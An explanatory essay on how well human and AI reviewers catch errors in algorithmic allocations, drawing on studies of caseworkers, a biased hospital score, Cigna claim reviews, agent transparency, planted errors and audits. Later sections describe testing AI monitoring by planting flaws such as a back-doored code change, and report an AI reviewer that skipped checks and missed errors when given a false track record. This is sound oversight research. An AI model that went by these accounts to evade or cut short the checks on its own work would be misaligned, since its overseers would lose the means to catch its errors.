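Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. Half the time, the household in greater need would also benefit more, so an override would gain nothing. Otherwise, it would gain either 2 or 10 extra months of stable housing, with equal probability. Saving the override for the last decision would therefore gain an average of 3 months (half of 6). The caseworker should override the rule today if the gain is 10 months, but save the override if the gain is 2 months, even though that means accepting a decision they know is worse.

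If the possible gains are instead 5 and 7 months, the average and the threshold stay the same, but both gains now exceed the threshold. The caseworker would use the override on the first decision 50% of the time, compared with 25% before. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, multiplying every gain by the same number doesn't change how often an ideal caseworker overrides. That frequency depends on the relative sizes of the gains. When they are similar, the caseworker uses overrides early and routinely, but when a few are enormous, waiting is better.

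Pokharel and colleagues studied records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no formal scoring tool, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override.

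Caseworkers made more of these overrides early in the week and early in the financial year. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and roughly 30–40% lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal financial year begins. Overrides also varied with the supply of housing. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week.

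The calendar pattern is consistent with a caseworker spending a budget early, but it doesn't show that any caseworker does this. Pokharel and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and point out that households who wait over the weekend may arrive on Monday in a worse state. The direction of the overrides also fits early spending poorly. In the model, a caseworker spends the budget by moving a household up to transitional housing, but the Monday increase is statistically clear only for moves down to a shelter, which the researchers treat as saving the budget. The differences between months are also clearer for moves down.

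The St. Louis caseworkers weren't reviewing a program's recommendations either, and may not have known they were departing from a rule. The study still gives a reason for caution about counting overrides. The day of the week or the number of empty beds can change the count even if the recommendations are just as good.

### A health score that doctors barely corrected

Reviewers did much less to correct a program that American hospitals used to allocate extra care (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*). The program helped select patients with complex needs for a scheme that gave them additional nurses and appointments. It scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

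The assumption failed for Black patients, who on average cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it understated how much care Black patients needed. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the scheme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 compared with 3.8).

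Doctors had a chance to correct this. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the program showed the doctor information from health records and insurance claims and prompted them to consider enrolling the patient. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the scheme with those other methods would have selected.

| Method of selection | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
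| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions, whatever the score | 29.2% |

Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over random selection. Actual enrolment raised it by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias, if any, though they were not responsible for the whole gap, because enrolment also depended on matters such as a patient's insurance and which clinic they attended.

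A doctor would have had difficulty noticing the problem, because a score that is somewhat too low for one patient looks reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares the health of many Black and white patients with the same score. The error is therefore subtle, like the outdated census in the relief plan. The hotline screeners, by contrast, had each family's file to check against.

Changing the program did far more to correct the problem than the doctors' review did. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own national data. Together they developed a version that predicted health as well as cost. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

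### Polish job centres and an American insurer

The doctors at least had a reason to look at each patient. In other systems, people have formally made decisions but shown little sign of considering them.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on details such as age, disability and time out of work, and on answers from an interview. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, those rated furthest from finding a job, were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. AlgorithmWatch attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

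Poland's labour ministry presented profiling as a way to fit help to individual needs and spend limited funds better. It described the program as an advisory tool and left the final decision to the clerk. Green's argument applies closely here, because the clerks' formal power to decide allowed the ministry to call the system advisory even though clerks hardly ever used that power. Outside institutions, rather than the clerks, ended the system. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government's data collection needed a proper basis in statute, and the government abandoned profiling the following year.

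The other case comes from a private company, the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a program that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. If the two don't match, the program passes the claim to a company doctor to reject. According to internal records, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. A former company doctor said that doctors could sign off 50 rejections at a time without opening a patient's file.

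Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims when the codes match, and that it uses simple sorting technology, not AI. It also said patients aren't denied care, because the checks take place after treatment. But a patient whose claim fails may still have to pay the bill.

Even if these replies are true, they don't show that the doctors really reviewed the claims. If the list is accurate and the codes are correct, most of the 300,000 rejections may have been right under the terms of the patients' insurance. But the doctors' checks would not be the reason, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who signed 50 rejections at once wouldn't have found out if a clinic had typed the wrong code or a patient had an unusual need for a test.

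### What an override rate leaves out

The Polish clerks probably neglected their work, given their lack of time and their fear of their supervisors, among other evidence. The low override rate alone doesn't prove this, because if the program had been right 99.5% of the time, a perfect clerk would have changed only one profile in 200.

The number of overrides depends on three quantities:

override rate = (share of wrong decisions × hit rate) + (share of correct decisions × false alarm rate)

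An agency can't work out the other rates from the override rate alone. Suppose two relief agencies each have a list of 1,000 deliveries, and the reviewer at each agency overrides ten.

| | Good program, careful reviewer | Poor program, absent-minded reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deliveries on the list | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong deliveries overridden | 8 | 6 |
| Correct deliveries overridden | 2 | 4 |
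| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 3% |
| Wrong deliveries that leave | 2 | 194 |

A high override rate is also ambiguous. The judges in Green's examples often overrode risk scores, which would look like active oversight in an annual report, but in many of those cases they jailed people who could have gone home.

Review can also change while the rate of agreement with the score stays steady. In Colorado, workers investigated children at each score about as often with the program as without it, but injuries fell with the program. An agency that tracked only how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the program made no difference.

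Setting a target for the override rate would make it even less informative. A clerk who had to change 5% of profiles could pick them at random, and a caseworker might use up a quota on small improvements before an urgent case arrived.

To tell the two relief agencies apart, someone would have to check the deliveries that the reviewers approved. An auditor who could recognise every error would probably find about ten in a random sample of 50 approved deliveries from the agency with the poor program, and none in a sample of the same size from the other.

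## Which changes help reviewers catch more errors?

An agency can audit approved deliveries to learn how many errors its reviewers miss. There are many proposals for helping reviewers catch more, but few of them have been tested. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Researchers have tried only some of the changes below on plans or allocations.

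| Change | Errors it could expose | Tests on allocation or planning |
|---|---|---|
| Show the program's reasons | Those the reviewer can check against another source | Several experiments with vehicles |
| Offer a filtered list, not one recommendation | Good options that the program ranked low | One experiment with missiles |
| Ask for a judgment first | Gross mismatches, large skews | None; one related test with writing plans |
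| Train people on real failures | Errors like those in the training | None |
| Plant known errors | Whatever kinds the agency plants | None |
| Check constraints automatically | Gross mismatches | None that measured the effect on reviewers |
| Send risky cases to people | Errors with visible warning signs | A simulation with AI agents |
| Audit cases at random | Any kind, if common enough | Real audits, such as those of German transplants |
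| Compare totals and groups | Broad skew | Real audits, such as that of the hospital program |
| Add an AI reviewer | Errors that contradict a source it can read | A simulation with AI agents |
| Slow decisions down | Errors that more time or news reveals | None that planted errors |

### Showing the program's reasons

A reviewer who knows why a program sent fuel to a depot can check whether the reason is true. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested this with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. Its advice was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Operators performed better the more of its reasoning the agent showed, without taking longer or having a heavier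 workload. In a similar task about defending a base, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also found that people made better decisions when the agent gave its reasons and uncertainties, but they responded more slowly.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments showing that extra information can easily backfire. Each had 60 participants, mostly young adults recruited through a university. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. The evidence against the wrong suggestions was in messages from a commander, which arrived among messages meant for other units.

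One group of 20 saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw the reason for each, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the underlying information was. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed dangers on the proposed route, and the agent explained how it had weighed them all.

| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | Approximate d′ |
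|---|---|---|---|
| Current route, no reasons | 46% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Current route, reasons | 81% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Current route, reasons and age | 56% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Both routes, no reasons | 83% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Both routes, reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Both routes, reasons and age | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |

(The percentages follow from each group's average number of errors, and d′ from the percentages.)

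In the first experiment, giving people reasons for the suggestions cut the average number of wrong ones they accepted from 3.25 to 1.14 out of six, with hardly any more false alarms. Six of the 20 people who weren't given reasons accepted every wrong suggestion. Adding the age of the information raised the average again, to 2.65. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer to the agent. A relief agency should still show its reviewers dates, since an old date is the best clue to an outdated census, but it could explain what the date means, for instance that the count predates the evacuation.

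In the second experiment, where the map showed both routes, reasons made no clear difference. People without reasons rejected far more wrong suggestions than those without reasons in the first experiment, but they also rejected four times as many correct ones, so their ability to tell the two apart (d′) hardly changed. The fuller map seems to have made them more willing to reject suggestions in general. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments. People who had reasons and the simpler map made the most correct decisions, 15.7 out of 18, compared with 14.1 for those who had the simpler map without reasons and about 13.3 for every group in the second experiment.

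The group that did best gave the agent the lowest usability rating, 41 out of 56, compared with 46 and 47 from the other two groups in the first experiment. An agency that chose between displays based on its reviewers' preferences could easily pick a worse one.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies of this kind, including work by Mercado and by Wright. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance and adding further information sometimes reduced it, but the studies gave no clear rule for how much to show.

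In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021), 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience watched 90-second recordings of drones searching for someone. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person, reported finding someone and began to follow the object. Five of the seven people with drone experience believed the report. The online workers answered 23% of questions about the mission correctly for this recording, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which the drone was right.

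Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment can't establish their conclusion that explanations made automation bias worse, because everyone received some explanation, and people might have believed the drone just as readily without one. Their evidence on explanation length is also thin. When two things happened at once, 64% of workers understood both after a short explanation and 48% after a detailed one, but only about 16 people watched each recording, and the recordings differed in other ways. Viewers most often complained that everything happened too fast.

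The convoy and drone results are compatible if explanations help only people who can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A convoy operator could compare a one-line reason with the commander's messages. A viewer checking the drone had to find the right video among several and recognise a small object while the map kept changing.

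Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models why the cost of checking matters so much. Suppose a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there and R minutes to fix it, and an error that gets through costs c minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if the program's error rate is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

If it is, the ideal reviewer checks until the share of cases that go out wrong has fallen to q†, no matter how often the program makes mistakes. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%, or eight to nine bad deliveries in 1,000. Halving the program's errors would save the reviewer time but wouldn't reduce the number that get through. An explanation that halved the search time would halve that number.

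The model assumes that the reviewer knows the program's error rate and cares about the damage as much as the agency does. Nobody has tested its formula on people. An agency can still use the model to judge a proposed explanation by timing how long reviewers take to find a known error with and without the explanation.

### Deciding first and practising on failures

Reviewers who form a view before they see the program's answer have something to compare it with. Requiring them to do so is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. In one-off decisions, according to *AI Watchdog*, such features reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias. The cadets who identified aircraft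 before receiving advice had a high catch rate, but everyone in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much answering first contributed.

The closest test involving plans is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Its 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another said what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. All four groups saw the plan first, so the experiment tested whether the questions made people more critical. It did not test the effect of forming an independent judgment before seeing the plan.

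People asked to look for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the paper recommends that approach. Their advantage was statistically clear only over people given the what-if question, not over people given no question. But in a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question.

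The second analysis may contain a mistake. It reverses the ranking of the four groups and shows people judging faulty outputs more accurately than sound ones, when the raw results show the opposite. Accidentally modelling wrong answers instead of right ones would produce this pattern. If that happened, the adjusted result would support the assumptions question. As published, the experiment doesn't settle whether either question helps.

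A relief reviewer can't plan 1,000 deliveries before opening the program's list, but could estimate how many each of the forty districts should get. At three minutes per district, this would take two hours. The estimates could expose the outdated census if the reviewer based them on recent field reports. They probably wouldn't expose the fuel diversion, because nobody can estimate a district's share precisely enough to notice a difference of twelve truckloads.

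Training can also give people a reason to check. In an experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that participants who had experienced rare failures of an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The experiment didn't involve allocation. An agency would also have to choose its training examples carefully, because a reviewer who has practised on errors involving closed bridges may look for more of those without checking the census data any more closely.

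The effects of training may fade as people stop doing the work themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs. They propose rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate friction and keeping up people's expertise in the task. They base these proposals on research into automation but don't test them. The relief agency could, for example, have reviewers plan a district by hand every week.

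### Planting known errors

Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they noticed them. This lets the airport measure how often screeners spot the weapons, and it gives screeners something to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related test for companies that let AI agents do much of their work. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change that opens a back door, and report the share that neither its monitoring software nor its staff caught. The paper cites American medical laboratories, which must test samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

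The proposed measure covers the whole chain of review. This matters because, according to the paper, less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so even reviewers who catch 90% of the flaws they see would stop very few overall.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If a relief reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. The agency could reach 100 by planting five errors in each of twenty weekly lists and combining the results, which is valid if the reviewer's performance stays roughly the same over that time.

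Planted errors should also make reviewers more willing to flag real ones, because they make errors more common. Take the more sensitive reviewer from the earlier calculations, who has a d′ of 2.1 and considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a needless flag. If 1,000 deliveries include ten real errors, this reviewer would ideally catch six and flag 34 correct deliveries. If the agency adds 40 planted errors and treats a missed one as seriously as a real one, the ideal reviewer catches eight or nine of the ten real errors but flags about 147 correct deliveries. The gain comes entirely from a lower threshold for flagging, since planted errors don't make the evidence clearer. Feedback on each planted error might also improve sensitivity, because practice with feedback can, but nobody has measured this for plans.

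Planting errors also has practical difficulties. The agency has to remove every planted error before the trucks leave, because any left in the plan will affect real deliveries. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Most importantly, the resulting hit rate applies only to errors like those the agency planted. To learn whether its reviewers could catch the official who diverts fuel, the agency would have to ask someone to invent an equally cunning diversion, with false damage scores and a plausible note, and keep it secret from the reviewers.

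### Rules, risk scores and audits

An agency can also have software check every line of a plan before it reaches reviewers. The software can flag broken constraints, such as vaccines on an open truck or a driver over the legal hours. This is the natural remedy for gross mismatches, and software doesn't get tired. But it catches only violations of written rules, which someone has to keep up to date.

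Automatic checks could also make the remaining human review worse. If a list has 20 wrong deliveries and software removes ten that are gross mismatches, the reviewer is left with the ten that are harder to see. Because errors are now about half as common, the reviewer needs roughly twice as much evidence to justify a flag. The reviewer may also think a checked list is safer than it is, as programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues did with code that had silent defects.

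Another option is to send people only the cases, or parts of cases, where they can help most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which questions about a case are worth a person's time when an AI system has already answered all of them. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking one question is:

value of asking = (effect on the outcome)² × (variance in people's answers that the AI can't predict)

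A question with an effect of 2 and an unexplained variance of 9 scores 36, while one with an effect of 3 and a variance of 1 scores 9. A large disagreement between people and the AI isn't enough for the rule to pick a question. If a program rates every village's damage exactly two points too high, the agency can subtract two points without asking anyone. A person's assessment is much more useful when the program gives almost every village the same score.

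Tan and colleagues tried the rule on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten questions about each paper. Human answers to just three of the ten questions predicted the papers' average review scores almost as well as human answers to all ten. Choosing questions by disagreement did much worse. However, a language model extracted the human answers from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered the selected questions directly. Tan and colleagues warn that this probably makes the results look better than they would be in use. They also measured how well the answers predicted scores, not whether reviewers caught planted errors.

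How much human review a program needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test called READY, in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. On the relief list, people would have to review 392 deliveries with the first system and 296 with the second. One likely reason is that some systems are better at signalling which of their answers are doubtful.

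Choosing what to audit by risk works well for errors that leave warning signs. It helped the auditors in the triage simulation, but an official who alters deliveries can keep them out of the high-risk group. Random audits prevent this because the official can't know which deliveries the auditor will pick. However, a modest random sample will usually miss the altered deliveries if there are only a handful.

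An audit also has to go deeper than the ordinary review, for instance by sending someone to the village or comparing its damage score with a recent photograph. The auditor should not know what the reviewer decided. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take a random sample of their systems' work and record each defect, how serious it was, how long it took to find, and what kind of human review the work had received. With such a record, the relief agency could see whether a one-minute reading misses errors more often than a phone call to the district does.

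Audits can show when an agency may safely stop reviewing, though this takes many of them. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule. If k randomly chosen cases all turn out to be correct, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

An agency needs 299 clean audits in a row to show that no more than 1% of deliveries are wrong, and almost 3,000 to show that no more than 0.1% are. The guarantee covers only the kind of work sampled, and it no longer holds if the program changes or someone starts to tamper with it.

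Comparing totals or groups is the best way to catch skew across many decisions. This kind of check, across thousands of patients, exposed the bias in the American hospital program after doctors had failed to correct it case by case. It takes little work once the data exist, but it needs an independent estimate of need and misses small diversions.

### AI systems that review other AI systems

An AI reviewer could check all 1,000 deliveries against every source it can open, which no person has time to do. Lijo tested one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs. Each brief gave nine figures for three companies, and some contained a planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's official accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten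 hours.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The model caught every error when it had to check everything. When it could choose how much to check, the amount depended on what Lijo told it about the program that wrote the drafts. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, and the model let no errors through when Lijo told it so. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and missed three-quarters of the errors, so 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

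Under the reviewer's instructions, nine lookups took 27 minutes and an error counted as a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. A false track record put the figure at 3%, which made skipping the full check sensible and led the reviewer to miss errors. When Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified, 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites research on code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection, while warning about it did not. An agency could similarly withhold the program's record from its AI reviewer and require a fixed set of checks.

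The experiment used one reviewer model and a task with exact answers, so it provides little evidence about judgments such as whether a district deserves thirty deliveries. It also couldn't show whether the reviewer had the same blind spots as the smaller Claude model that wrote the drafts, because Lijo planted the errors and the smaller model made none of its own in 140 briefs. In a separate comparison without planted errors, having the smaller model write and the larger one review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger one write the brief alone, and it was no more accurate.

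A second reviewer can add much less when both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of errors and a person misses 40%. If their misses are independent, only 8% of errors get past both. If the person misses everything the AI misses, 20% get past both, and the person adds nothing. Two models that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes, though using a different company's model may reduce this overlap. Any two reviewers who rely on the old census will approve the same deliveries, so catching the census's errors requires a different source of information, such as the camp's register.

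An AI reviewer is best suited to catching errors that contradict a document it can open, including many gross mismatches and some subtle errors that people miss because checking takes too long. A manipulator who can alter those documents can also deceive the AI reviewer, and may be able to try different versions until one passes.

### Slowing down

The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to require a pause before they decide. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a ten-second pause between the AI's recommendation and the person's decision, used only when the person's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced overreliance and made the final decisions more accurate. A different delay, shown with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help people who trusted the AI too little. Participants judged single recommendations, and ten seconds may be enough to reconsider one of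 those. On the relief list, a ten-second pause for every delivery would add nearly three hours without giving the reviewer time to phone anyone.

Limiting each reviewer's caseload would help more when checks take a fixed amount of time. If a proper check takes four minutes, the list needs about 67 hours of work, or nine people each working an eight-hour shift. If the agency doesn't have that many reviewers, the deliveries over the limit will either wait or leave without review. No experiment described here has varied the caseload of people who review allocations and counted the planted errors they caught.

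A delay before an irreversible action can help reviewers catch errors because it gives new information time to arrive. The British inquiry thought the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. A relief agency could hold its trucks until the morning road bulletin.

A serious objection to waiting is that it also harms people whose deliveries were correct. Suppose that holding all 1,000 deliveries for an hour raises the reviewer's hit rate from 30% to 60%. If 20 of the deliveries are wrong, the reviewer stops 12 of them instead of six, so about 167 deliveries are held for each extra error caught. The agency has to decide whether that is worthwhile. It might be for blankets, but it probably isn't for insulin going to a district that has run out.

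The same comparison can also show when working faster isn't worth the extra errors. Lijo applies it to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on a problem it handled badly. One group using GPT-4 finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was worth it only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

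An agency can reduce the number of delays for each wrong delivery it stops by holding only the deliveries that look riskiest. If it holds 100, and these include half of the errors, the same rise in the hit rate stops three more wrong deliveries, with about 33 delayed for each one stopped. It could also exempt cargo that people need within hours and hold cargo that is easy to steal and hard to recover. A rule based on cargo type would delay the diverted fuel even if the official had made each delivery look ordinary, but the reviewer would still have to use the hour to find out what the depot does with its fuel.
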